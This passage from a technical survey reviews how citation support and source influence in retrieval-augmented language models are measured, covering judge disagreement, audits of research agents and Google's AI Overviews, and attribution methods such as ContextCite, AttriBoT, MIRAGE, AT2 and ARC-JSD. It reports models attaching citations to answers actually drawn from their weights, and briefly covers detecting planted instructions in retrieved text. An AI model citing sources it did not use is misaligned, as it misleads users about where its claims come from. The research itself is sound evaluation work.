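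Human labels can also be unreliable. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compares human assessors with GPT-4o on the output of 45 systems. The assessors and GPT-4o gave the same label in 56% of cases when the assessors worked from scratch, and in 72% when they edited GPT-4o's labels. Most disagreements concerned partial support. Another person, who rechecked disputed cases without knowing who had given which label, agreed more often with GPT-4o than with the original assessor. Some of the original assessors had apparently not read the passages carefully.

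### Disagreement over scientific citations

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, measured how such differences affect a published error rate. They generated answers with four open models of 27 to 35 billion parameters, using the prompts of two literature-review systems, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and a plain baseline. Five automatic judges then scored the same answers. The most lenient judge found about 3% of citations unsupported on the baseline, while the strictest found roughly 14 to 18% across the systems.

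The researchers compared three judges in more detail on 300 of the cited sentences. The judges agreed well on which citations had support (0.90 to 0.96) but poorly on which to flag (0.27 to 0.30). The score for flagged citations is twice the number that both judges flag, divided by the sum of their flags. If two judges each flag 20 of 300 citations and have 6 flags in common, the score is 12/40, or 0.30, even though they give the same verdict on 272 citations. Judges with a high overall agreement rate can therefore still flag mostly different citations for a reader to check.

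Much of the difference comes from the threshold each judge uses to accept a claim as supported. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels, a small trained judge, AttrScore-3B, accepted 90% of the supported claims but rejected only 54% of the unsupported ones. An entailment model accepted 25% of the supported claims and rejected 97% of the unsupported ones. Yet the two ranked claims about equally well (AUROC 0.88 and 0.90).

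These error rates do not carry over directly to the agents' answers. If the entailment model had also rejected 75% of supported citations in those answers, it would have flagged at least 75% of all citations, rather than the 14 to 18% it did flag. Ding and colleagues' warning about new datasets seems to apply here too.

Goo and colleagues suggest fixing the number of misses instead of trusting a judge's own cut-off. An operator collects n citations that humans have labelled unsupported, has the judge score each one, and sorts the scores from low to high. For a tolerated miss rate α, the cut-off is the score at position

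k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

With 99 unsupported citations and a tolerance of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th-lowest score. Flagging every citation that scores at or below it catches at least 90% of new unsupported citations on average, as long as they resemble the original 99. The method worked on held-out questions about research papers, where the unsupported examples were unrelated passages from the same paper. The same cut-off caught only 37% of the unsupported claims in SciFact, where the passages are on the right topic but do not back the claim. Wrong citations in real answers tend to be of this harder kind, so an operator would have to label some of them before setting the cut-off.

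### How research agents and AI search products score

A research agent searches the web many times and writes a long report with citations. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions and scored each pair of claim and citation on three dimensions. *Link Works* records whether the web address opens. *Relevant Content* records whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and *Fact Check* whether it supports the specific facts. Despite its name, Fact Check measures support and not truth. A claim fails if the page contradicts it, does not mention it or leaves the judge uncertain. Seven of the 14 models scored as follows:

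| Model | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Nearly all links lead to working pages about the right subject, so a reader who opens a few will learn little about the Fact Check score. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

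Cited sources supported the models' claims less often when the models were allowed to search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and page visits) from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's Fact Check score fell from 78.6% to 16.7% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. The other two scores stayed above 92%. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

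The scoring method may account for part of this. It judges each citation separately, so when a sentence correctly combines two sources and cites both, both citations can fail. ALCE would judge the two passages together and pass the sentence. Reports that draw on more sources probably contain more such sentences. The topic check also used only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the fact check had the same limit, it would have missed evidence further down, and Goo and colleagues found that cutting passages short can inflate the unsupported rate severalfold. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they give no agreement rate. The ranking of the three dimensions is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

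Hirsch and colleagues looked for the stage at which claims lose the support of their sources. They studied three open research systems in which searcher agents summarise web pages, researcher agents write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator agent assembles the report. For each sampled sentence, a GPT-5 mini judge checked whether the writing agent's input supported it and whether that agent had carried the right citations forward. The judge's verdicts matched human labels for 76% of 50 sentences.

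Searchers that summarised one page at a time made mistakes in 0.9 to 14.9% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a searcher that summarised all the results of a query together made mistakes in 62%. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, but only about 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its input did not support. In the rest, the content matched the input, but the citations were missing or incomplete, or the input had no citations. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited material and giving it original excerpts instead of notes raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points.

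Audits of AI search products go back to 2023. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) reports human annotators' scores for four early products, with citation recall ranging from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for perplexity.ai. Google's AI Overviews have since reached far more people, and two 2026 audits of them have sharply different findings.

Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 overviews for trending searches in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 claims. Of these, 11.0% lacked support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while the cited page described a loop around it without entering orbit. The judge matched the human label on 98 of the 100 verdicts checked.

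Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The 8-billion-parameter classifier they used, HallOumi, found support for only 47.1% of the cited statements. HallOumi was stricter than human coders in a 100-statement test, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45 to 69%). Of all statements, cited or not, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, Google's overview included advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which was not in any of the cited pages.

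The two estimates of the share of claims lacking support are about one in nine and more than two in five. Agnoli and colleagues attribute the gap to their harder questions and the different judge. They also scored longer statements against only the pages attached to each one, so a true statement next to the wrong link counted as a failure, whereas Xu and colleagues scored single facts against every page the overview cited. No one has applied both methods to the same overviews, and neither figure can serve as a general error rate for the product.

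### Support does not show that the model used the source

All these checks compare a claim with a text. They use no information about how the model arrived at the claim, so they cannot detect post-rationalization.

In one ALCE experiment, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions without any passages, and a search program then attached the closest passage to each sentence. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the average citation recall was 26.7%, even though none of the passages could have influenced the answers.

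A high support score does not show that the claim is true. Goo and colleagues tested their AttrScore judge on PubMedQA, where the task is to decide whether a medical study answers its question with yes or no. The judge's verdicts matched the correct answers barely more often than chance (kappa 0.02), which is to be expected because the judge only compares a claim with a passage.

In the health audit, support and accuracy were likewise unrelated. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria physicians had written for each question. Overviews with well-supported statements scored no higher than others (correlation 0.01), and those without any citations received 40.4% of the points for accuracy and completeness, against 39.2% for those with citations. Gemini, the model behind the overviews, may have answered largely from its weights and found matching pages afterwards.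 The cited pages may also have been out of date or lacked the consensus advice the physicians expected. Agnoli and colleagues write that distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without the retrieved pages.

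## Measuring influence by removing passages

Agnoli and colleagues say their audit would need to compare an answer with and without the retrieved pages. This comparison shows whether the pages made any difference. To find out which page mattered, researchers remove smaller parts of the context (ablation). Each time, the model processes the shortened context followed by the original answer, rather than writing a new one, and the software records the probability of each token in that answer.

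Developers need access to those probabilities to do this. According to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), services that offer a model only through an API typically don't supply them for text the user chooses. Most of the results below therefore come from open models.

### Three scores for a passage

Let v(S) be the probability of the answer when the context contains only the passages in the set S. Researchers commonly use three scores for a passage A:

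- The single-passage score is v(A alone) − v(no passages), the gain from giving the model only A.
- The leave-one-out score is v(all passages) − v(all except A), the loss from removing A from the full context.
- The Shapley value is the average gain from adding A, taken over every order in which the passages could be added one at a time. It comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of joint work among the participants.

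Suppose "45 newton metres" has a probability of 0.1 without passages A and B. In one version of the manual, both passages contain the torque table. Either one alone raises the probability to 0.9, and so do both together. Each passage then has a single-passage score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but a leave-one-out score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, because the other copy is still there. A's Shapley value is 0.4, the average of the 0.8 it adds when it comes first and the 0 it adds when it comes second. B's is the same.

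In another version, passage A says that the P-40 has M12 casing bolts, and passage B gives the torque for M12 bolts. Neither passage raises the probability alone, but together they raise it to 0.9. The single-passage scores are therefore 0, and the leave-one-out scores are 0.8. Passage A adds nothing when it comes first and 0.8 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is again 0.4.

| Situation | Single-passage score | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
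|---|---|---|---|
| Either passage is enough | 0.8 each | 0 each | 0.4 each |
| The model needs both passages | 0 each | 0.8 each | 0.4 each |
| The model knows the answer from training (0.9 throughout) | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

Shapley values always add up to the total gain from the context, which is 0.8 here. Leave-one-out scores add up to 0 when either passage is enough and to 1.6 when the model needs both. But the Shapley values are the same in both versions of the manual, so a technician can't tell from them whether removing one passage would change the answer.

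The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation. Calculating it exactly requires the answer's probability for every subset of the passages. For 20 passages, that means 1,048,576 contexts, compared with 21 for leave-one-out. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes exact calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents, and warns that documents fetched for the same question tend to overlap.

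### ContextCite

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates a score for every sentence from a few dozen random removals. The software splits the context into sentences and draws random subsets, giving each sentence an even chance of staying. For each subset, the model computes the probability p of its original answer, and the software converts p to a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). It then fits a linear equation:

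logit(p) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v_j is 1 if sentence j stayed in the context and 0 if the software removed it. The fitted weight w_j is the score of sentence j. The logit is easier to fit than the probability itself, because a linear equation can produce any number and a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. If removing the torque table lowers the answer's probability from 0.85 to 0.05, the logit falls from 1.7 to −2.9, so the table would get a weight of about 4.7.

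In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite used 32 removals. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, so ContextCite uses a variant called LASSO, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes small weights to exactly zero, which works well if only a few sentences matter. In this example, two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was nearly the sum of their separate effects. In theory, the number of removals needed grows in proportion to the number of influential sentences, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences.

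Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate such scores with two tests. The top-k log-probability drop measures what happens when the k highest-scoring sentences are missing:

drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k, Q)

A fall from 0.85 to 0.05 gives a drop of ln(0.85/0.05), or about 2.8. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses new random removals. For each one, the software adds up the scores of the remaining sentences to predict the effect. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities of the answer. It is 1 if the scores put all the removals in the right order.

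The researchers ran both tests on answers and summaries by Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out and three baselines that need less computation (attention weights, gradients, and the similarity between a sentence and the answer). More removals sometimes improved its results further. When the researchers scored single words instead of sentences, ContextCite's LDS was lower, possibly because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

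Influential sentences can also help to check an answer. In another experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B whether its own answers were correct, showing it either the whole context or only the sentences that ContextCite had ranked highest. The model distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better when it was shown only the selected sentences.

The method takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, although the runs can happen in parallel and the same removals work for every statement in the answer. It can also miss the source of a statement that the model derived from an earlier part of its own answer. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age may appear to have no source. Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of those that remain. In a manual, removing a heading could make a torque table appear to belong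 to another pump.

Duplicates are another problem because their effects aren't additive. With only two passages, no penalty, and every combination tried equally often, both versions of the pump manual would give each passage a weight of 2.2. If the torque table appeared five times, a given copy would matter only when the other four were absent, which happens in one-sixteenth of random contexts, and its weight would fall to about 0.3.

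### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, kept the leave-one-out score and reduced the computation. They define the score of passage i in logarithms:

score(i) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without i)

Measuring the influence of 98 sentences by removing them one at a time takes 99 runs of the model, one with the full context and one for each removal. AttriBoT combines several techniques to reduce this computation.

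- Caching reuses earlier computation. A language model processes text from left to right, so when the software removes sentence 50, the results for sentences 1 to 49 are still valid. In theory this saves about half the work. In practice it made the calculation 1.6 times faster, and the scores changed only by rounding errors.
- Hierarchical search removes whole paragraphs first and then scores single sentences only in the highest-scoring paragraphs. With ten paragraphs of ten sentences, keeping two paragraphs reduces 100 removals to 30, and the last 20 use a context one-fifth as long.
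- A small model from the same family can take the place of the large one. It doesn't write an answer, but computes the probability of the large model's answer.
- Pruning uses the small model to discard most passages, and the large model then scores the rest.

The researchers tested these shortcuts on Llama 3.1 70B. On HotpotQA, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. The large model's sentence scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter model. Keeping only the 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-scoring sentences retained 85% of the sentences that stood out in the large model's scores. Combining the methods made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so scoring an answer could take one-thirtieth as long as writing it.

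On three sets of questions, Liu and colleagues found AttriBoT as accurate as ContextCite with several orders of magnitude less computation. But they defined accuracy as agreement with exact leave-one-out scores, so the comparison favours a method designed to approximate those scores. AttriBoT has the same trouble with duplicates. If the torque table appears in two chapters, the hierarchical search may discard both copies before it scores any sentences.

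*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares the two methods on Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models. ContextCite had the higher LDS in all nine combinations of model and dataset, usually by a small margin. On the drop after removing one passage, AttriBoT scored higher with both Qwen3 models and ContextCite scored higher with Llama. By definition, no method can beat exact leave-one-out on that measure, so ContextCite's lead with Llama probably comes from AttriBoT's approximations or how the researchers set it up.

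Neither AttriBoT nor ContextCite guarantees how close its estimates are. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for an algorithm that gradually reduces the model's attention to tokens instead of deleting them, provided that the answer's score is a smooth function of these reductions. Each run changes the attention to many tokens at once in random directions and uses backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, to get information about every token. Estimating all the leave-one-out scores to within an error proportional to ε takes a number of runs proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, however long the context is.

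The condition, called stability, is that the effects of interactions between tokens shrink rapidly as the interactions become more complicated. The researchers observed behaviour consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model than most assistants use. Each run also takes more computation than an ordinary one, and the algorithm needs access to the model's internal computation.

### Facts that appear more than once

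Duplicates are common in real documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined two benchmarks of questions about long documents with tables and charts. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions depended on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as evidence. In financial reports, the share was 54% (14 of 26 questions). The language model Claude did the annotation, and two human reviewers found that it had missed some copies. Correcting for their findings raises the 19.5% to roughly 30%, though the correction rests on a small sample.

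The researchers then tested four models on questions whose facts appeared more than once. They first covered the marked location in the document and then every known copy of the fact. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct.

| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct with the marked location covered | Still correct with all known copies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
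| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

For 41 to 56% of the correct answers, covering one location didn't change the answer, but covering every location made it wrong. Leave-one-out would give the marked location a low score in these cases, and a user might wrongly conclude that the model hadn't used the document. The samples are small. Some answers also stayed correct because a value was still visible in a figure or logo, so the true dependence on the document may be higher.

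ContextCite split the credit between the copies, as expected from the arithmetic above. With Qwen3-4B and 128 removals, the marked passage scored about a third as high as a passage with a unique fact. The scores of all the copies added up to about the score of one passage with a unique fact.

One remedy is to remove all copies of a fact together. Yuan and colleagues had a model search for copies and covered those it found. For the three open models, this achieved 78% of the additional effect of covering every annotated copy. Removing them together shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used.

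### The document Influence Score

Users who can't get token probabilities can instead ask the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026), in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, based their Influence Score on semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the meanings of sampled answers are spread. It is low if all the answers mean the same thing and high if they contradict each other. For document i,

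Influence Score(i) = H(all documents) − H(document i alone)

where H is the semantic entropy of the answers. The researchers put the cost at 2k + 1 queries for k documents, or 11 for five, and each query requires several sampled answers.

They tested the score on GPT-4, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1 by replacing one of five retrieved documents with planted text. The planted document had the highest score for 86% of 3,000 wrong answers, compared with 20% for a random guess, and was always among the top three. But asking the model to name its main source worked nearly as well, with success rates 1 to 7 percentage points lower in each of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The detailed results also contain an error, because for GPT-4 on Natural Questions the planted document is reported as ranking first in 87% of cases but in the top two in only 85%.

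A more basic limitation of the formula is that H(all documents) is the same for every document, so the ranking depends only on how consistent the answers are when the model sees each document alone. That makes the formula close to a single-passage score. The score also doesn't depend on which answer the assistant gave. If the genuine manual alone always produces "45" and a false bulletin alone always produces "60", both get the same score, whichever figure the assistant reported.

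In a second experiment, the researchers generated one answer from the two highest-scoring documents and another from the remaining three. GPT-4 judged the first closer to the original answer in 88 to 97% of cases. Human judges mostly agreed, but for some questions they had trouble choosing. In those cases the model had answered from its own knowledge, and both answers were similar to the original.

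### When the model already knows the fact

Trinh and colleagues illustrate this problem with pandas, a Python library for working with tables of data. A passage in the documentation correctly says that the command df.append() works in pandas 1.x, and the assistant gives that answer. If the model already learned this in training, removing the passage barely changes the answer's probability, so the passage scores close to zero, just like an irrelevant one, even though it supports the answer. The last row of the earlier table shows the same result for all three scores.

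The researchers tested this by training models on known material. They built 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with a context of six passages. Three passages came from texts on which they further trained the models, and three came from texts they left out of this training. GPT-4o joined the six passages into one continuous text. After the extra training, Llama 3 8B answered 76.6% of the questions correctly without any context, up from 42.2%, and Qwen3-8B answered 96.8% correctly, up from 53.8%.

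They then applied four attribution methods to the models before and after the training: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM (a search method for long contexts) and TokenShapley. The first three calculate their scores from the answer's probability, and their scores fell after the training. TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the answer and the context, and its scores changed only slightly. The passage rankings changed under all four methods, with agreement between the rankings before and after training of 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

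Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the training material. They assumed that a relevant passage with a low score contained information the model had already learned in training. The methods labelled about half the passages correctly, as guessing would, and the best result was 52%. Changing the cut-off didn't help, since the AUC (the same measure as AUROC) was about 0.5 for every method.

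Removal methods fail for facts the model already knows, because deleting a passage from the context doesn't delete what the model learned in training. The usual tests of attribution don't detect this failure, because the log-probability drop and the LDS both measure the effect of removing text. A method can therefore do well on both tests even if it gives a score of zero to a passage that states a known fact.

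The researchers therefore changed the definition of a good score, so that a passage counts as important if it helps the model answer correctly. They take the highest-scoring passages and measure the model's accuracy with no context, with the full context, with only those passages, and with everything except those passages. Suppose the accuracies are 40%, 80%, 70% and 60%. The selected passages alone recover 30 of the 40 points that the full context adds (0.75), and removing them lowers accuracy by 20 of those 40 points (0.50). The task score is the geometric mean of these two figures, about 0.61. The researchers calculate it on the model before the extra training, then take its harmonic mean with the stability of the ranking.

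The results for Qwen3-8B show how much the choice of test matters. The first column uses HotpotQA, and the others use the cybersecurity questions.

| Method | LDS | Task score (top three passages) | Stability of the ranking | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| AttriBoT | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| TracLLM | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| TokenShapley | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

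TokenShapley ranks last on the LDS and first on the combined score. The combined score makes it a better method only if a passage should keep its score after the model has learned its content, as the new definition assumes. Under the definition of influence used here, the score should fall, because the model would now give the same answer without the passage. The new definition partly measures whether a passage supports the answer. The unstable rankings show that scores depend on what the model knows, but that is a fault only if the scores are meant to identify useful evidence.

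The near-chance result also needs careful interpretation, because for this test Trinh and colleagues kept only questions that the model could answer without context after the extra training. The model didn't strictly need any of the passages, whether or not it had trained on them, so a removal method had little difference to detect. The labels record which collection a passage came from, not whether the model relied on it for the answer. The test also depends on the assumption that a short period of extra training produces the same kind of knowledge as the original training.

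Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, studied the same problem without training the models. They replaced a value in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. For example, if a figure in a manual is changed from 45 to 52 newton metres, an assistant that still answers 45 must have taken the figure from its weights, while one that answers 52 followed the manual. In tests on six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2 to 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from the weights. In the four larger models, 89 to 100% of these answers included a citation, even though no passage still contained the value.

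How often a model keeps the original value depends on how far the false value is from it. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original in 4.6% of cases when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. The researchers at first overlooked the passages' titles and changed only the text. The model could still read the true value in the titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

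Abbas and colleagues then checked whether removal scores predicted which answers came from the weights. Leave-one-out reached an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67 across the six models. ContextCite, which they ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, reached 0.51, about the same as guessing. They suggest that removing a passage lowers support for every possible value, whereas replacing a value forces the model to choose between two.

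The best signal compared the model's predictions with and without the context at the position of the disputed number. Its average AUROC was 0.79, but it mostly reflected whether the model knew the original value. Qwen2.5-7B could produce that value without context for 220 answers, yet it followed the altered passage in 191 of them. Even with this signal, no more than 45% of the flagged answers had come from the model's weights, so most warnings to users would have been false alarms.

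Replacing values can also give a misleading result. A model that normally relies on a passage may reject an altered version because the new value looks wrong, and the test would then attribute the answer to the model's weights. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, reported the false value but also gave the true one and said the source seemed mistaken.

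## Reading influence from attention, gradients and hidden states

Measuring influence by removing passages requires running the model many times. As a model processes the context and writes an answer, it computes internal values that link each answer token to each context token. Several methods use these values instead of removing text, or remove a limited amount of text to help interpret them.

### Attention weights and gradients

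A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates it layer by layer. In every layer, several attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head gives every earlier token i a weight:

weight(i) = exp(bᵢ) / Σ exp(bⱼ), where bᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

The head computes the vector q from the token it is updating and the vector kᵢ from token i, and d is the length of these vectors. With three earlier tokens and b values of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and they always add up to 1. The simplest passage score averages the weights over all heads, layers, answer tokens and passage tokens.

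A gradient measures how much the answer's probability would change if the numbers representing a token changed very slightly. A single backward pass, which works from the answer back to the input, computes the gradients for the whole context. Adding up their sizes over a passage's tokens gives the passage's gradient score. However, a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. If the probability p follows the usual S-shaped curve, its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but about 0.01 at 0.99. A passage can therefore get a low score just because the model is already certain of the answer.

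Averaging attention over every token in a passage can also mislead. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, found that attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, such as full stops, where the model may collect the content of a sentence. If 5 tokens in a 100-token passage carry the signal, the other 95 mostly add noise to the average.

Different heads also attend to different parts of the text. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) asked the small model Phi-3.5-mini for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football report. One head attended strongly to the three field goal distances, while two others attended to unrelated parts of the report. Averaging attention across all the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

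### MIRAGE: from answer tokens to passages

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a method that uses gradients only for the answer tokens that depend on the context. MIRAGE needs the question, the retrieved documents, the finished answer and the model's weights.

First, the software runs the model on the answer with and without the documents. For each answer token, it measures how much the predicted probabilities shift, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical. It selects the tokens whose shift is at least one standard deviation above the answer's average. If the shifts for "45", "newton" and "metres" are 2.4, 0.1 and 0, the threshold is about 1.9, so only "45" is selected.

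Next, the software finds the token the model would have been most likely to produce without the documents, say "60". It computes the gradient of p("45") − p("60") for every token in the context, keeps the top 5% of tokens, and cites the documents that contain them. This takes two ordinary runs plus one backward pass for each selected answer token.

On a set of short questions in five languages, MIRAGE matched human labels in 83.4% of cases, or 86.7% with a threshold tuned on 142 labelled examples. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters matched the labels in 84.2% of cases when everything was first translated into English, and in 68.0% otherwise. On longer answers by Zephyr 7B, an open model, MIRAGE reached a citation F1 of 45.6, against 30.6 for self-citation, where Zephyr left more than half of its sentences without a citation. With Llama 2 7B, MIRAGE's F1 was only slightly higher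 than self-citation's (27.6 against 26.0), and its citation precision was lower (26.2 against 37.9).

The human labels and the F1 score both record whether a document supports the answer, so these figures don't measure whether it influenced the answer. Like the removal methods, the first step misses documents that state a fact the model could have given without them.

### AT2: learning which heads to trust

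AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, learns a coefficient θ for every attention head, so that heads that help predict the effect of removing text count for more:

score(passage) = Σ θₕ × attention of head h to the passage

Suppose one head gives the torque table 0.30 attention and the paint passage 0.05, while a second head gives them 0.10 and 0.35. A plain average gives both passages 0.20. With coefficients of 0.9 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, the torque table scores 0.28 and the paint passage 0.08.

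To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples, made 32 random removals for each, and recorded the probability of the original answer each time. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the passage scores predicted these probabilities as well as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs for each model, as many as ContextCite would need for 2,000 answers with the same number of removals. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of a single run.

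On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite's approach with many removals, and better than gradients or average attention. The comparison used the log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score from the previous section, which both measure influence. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

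Wang and colleagues got more mixed results when they used AT2 to find planted text in contexts given to Llama-3.1-8B. Each method selected five passages, and the table shows what share of them contained planted text.

| Planted text | Dataset | Gradients | Average attention | AT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | MuSiQue | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Instructions | NarrativeQA | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
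| Instructions | QMSum | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| False statements | Natural Questions | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| False statements | HotpotQA | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| False statements | MS MARCO | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

AT2 did better than the plain average on instructions but worse on false statements. Wang and colleagues suspect that the most useful attention heads differ between tasks, which would limit how far one set of coefficients can be reused. Gradients performed poorly throughout.

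Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that attention reflects all the tokens the model might write next, not only the one it writes. If the model gives "45" a probability of 0.5 and "60" a probability of 0.4, it will probably attend to the evidence for both figures. AT2 could then give a high score to a false bulletin even though the assistant reported the correct torque. AT2 also ignores interactions between tokens, so it may misjudge two passages that matter only in combination.

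### ARC-JSD: comparing whole distributions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, return to removing one sentence at a time, but they compare more than the probability of the original answer. At each answer token, their method, ARC-JSD, compares the probabilities of all possible tokens with and without the sentence. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M is the average of P and Q

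The JSD lies between 0 and 1 bit. If removing the torque table lowers the probability of "45" from 0.90 to 0.05, and a single alternative has the remaining probability in both cases, the JSD is about 0.62 bits. ARC-JSD sums these values over the answer and identifies the sentence with the highest total as the main source.

The method runs the model once for each sentence in the context and once with the full context. It needs no training or gradients. Li and colleagues report that it is up to three times as fast as earlier methods, but the speedup depends on the length of the context. In their tests, contexts averaged about 5 sentences in TyDi QA and about 94 in MuSiQue. ContextCite with 32 removals needs fewer runs than this method on the longer MuSiQue contexts.

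The researchers tested four Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on up to 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. They counted an attribution as correct if the dataset marked its top sentence as evidence. By this measure, ARC-JSD was on average about 10.7% more accurate than the other methods, which included ContextCite and MIRAGE. This measure, too, is partly a test of support, because a model may have used a sentence that the dataset doesn't mark.

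The researchers then looked for the parts of the model responsible. They compared the output of each attention head and MLP layer with and without the top sentence, translating these outputs directly into token probabilities. The most affected heads were mostly in the later layers, and the most affected MLP layers were in the middle and later ones. Unlike the activation patching of citations described earlier, this comparison alone doesn't show that a component causes the answer, so the researchers also disabled components. Disabling ten top-ranked heads shifted the output by 2.23 on average, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The difference is not decisive because the random results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.76.

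They also weakened the five top-ranked heads and MLP layers in Qwen2-7B when these appeared to push the model away from its answer. On 200 HotpotQA questions, the share of answers that contradicted a correct source fell from 13.4% to 8.2%, a difference of about ten answers. Weakening random components reduced the share only to 12.7%.

Li and colleagues suggest telling the user that the model used no passage if every sentence has an ARC-JSD score below 0.02 bits. This warning would be useful when the model answers from its weights. But like other leave-one-out methods, ARC-JSD gives low scores to facts that appear more than once in the retrieved text, so the system could wrongly report that the model used no passage.

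The paper's numbers also need checking before anyone adopts such a cut-off. It reports a score of 41.86 for one four-word answer, far above the maximum possible for so few tokens. It lists rank correlations between 6.65 and 8.06, although a correlation cannot exceed 1.

### When the search and the answer rely on different documents

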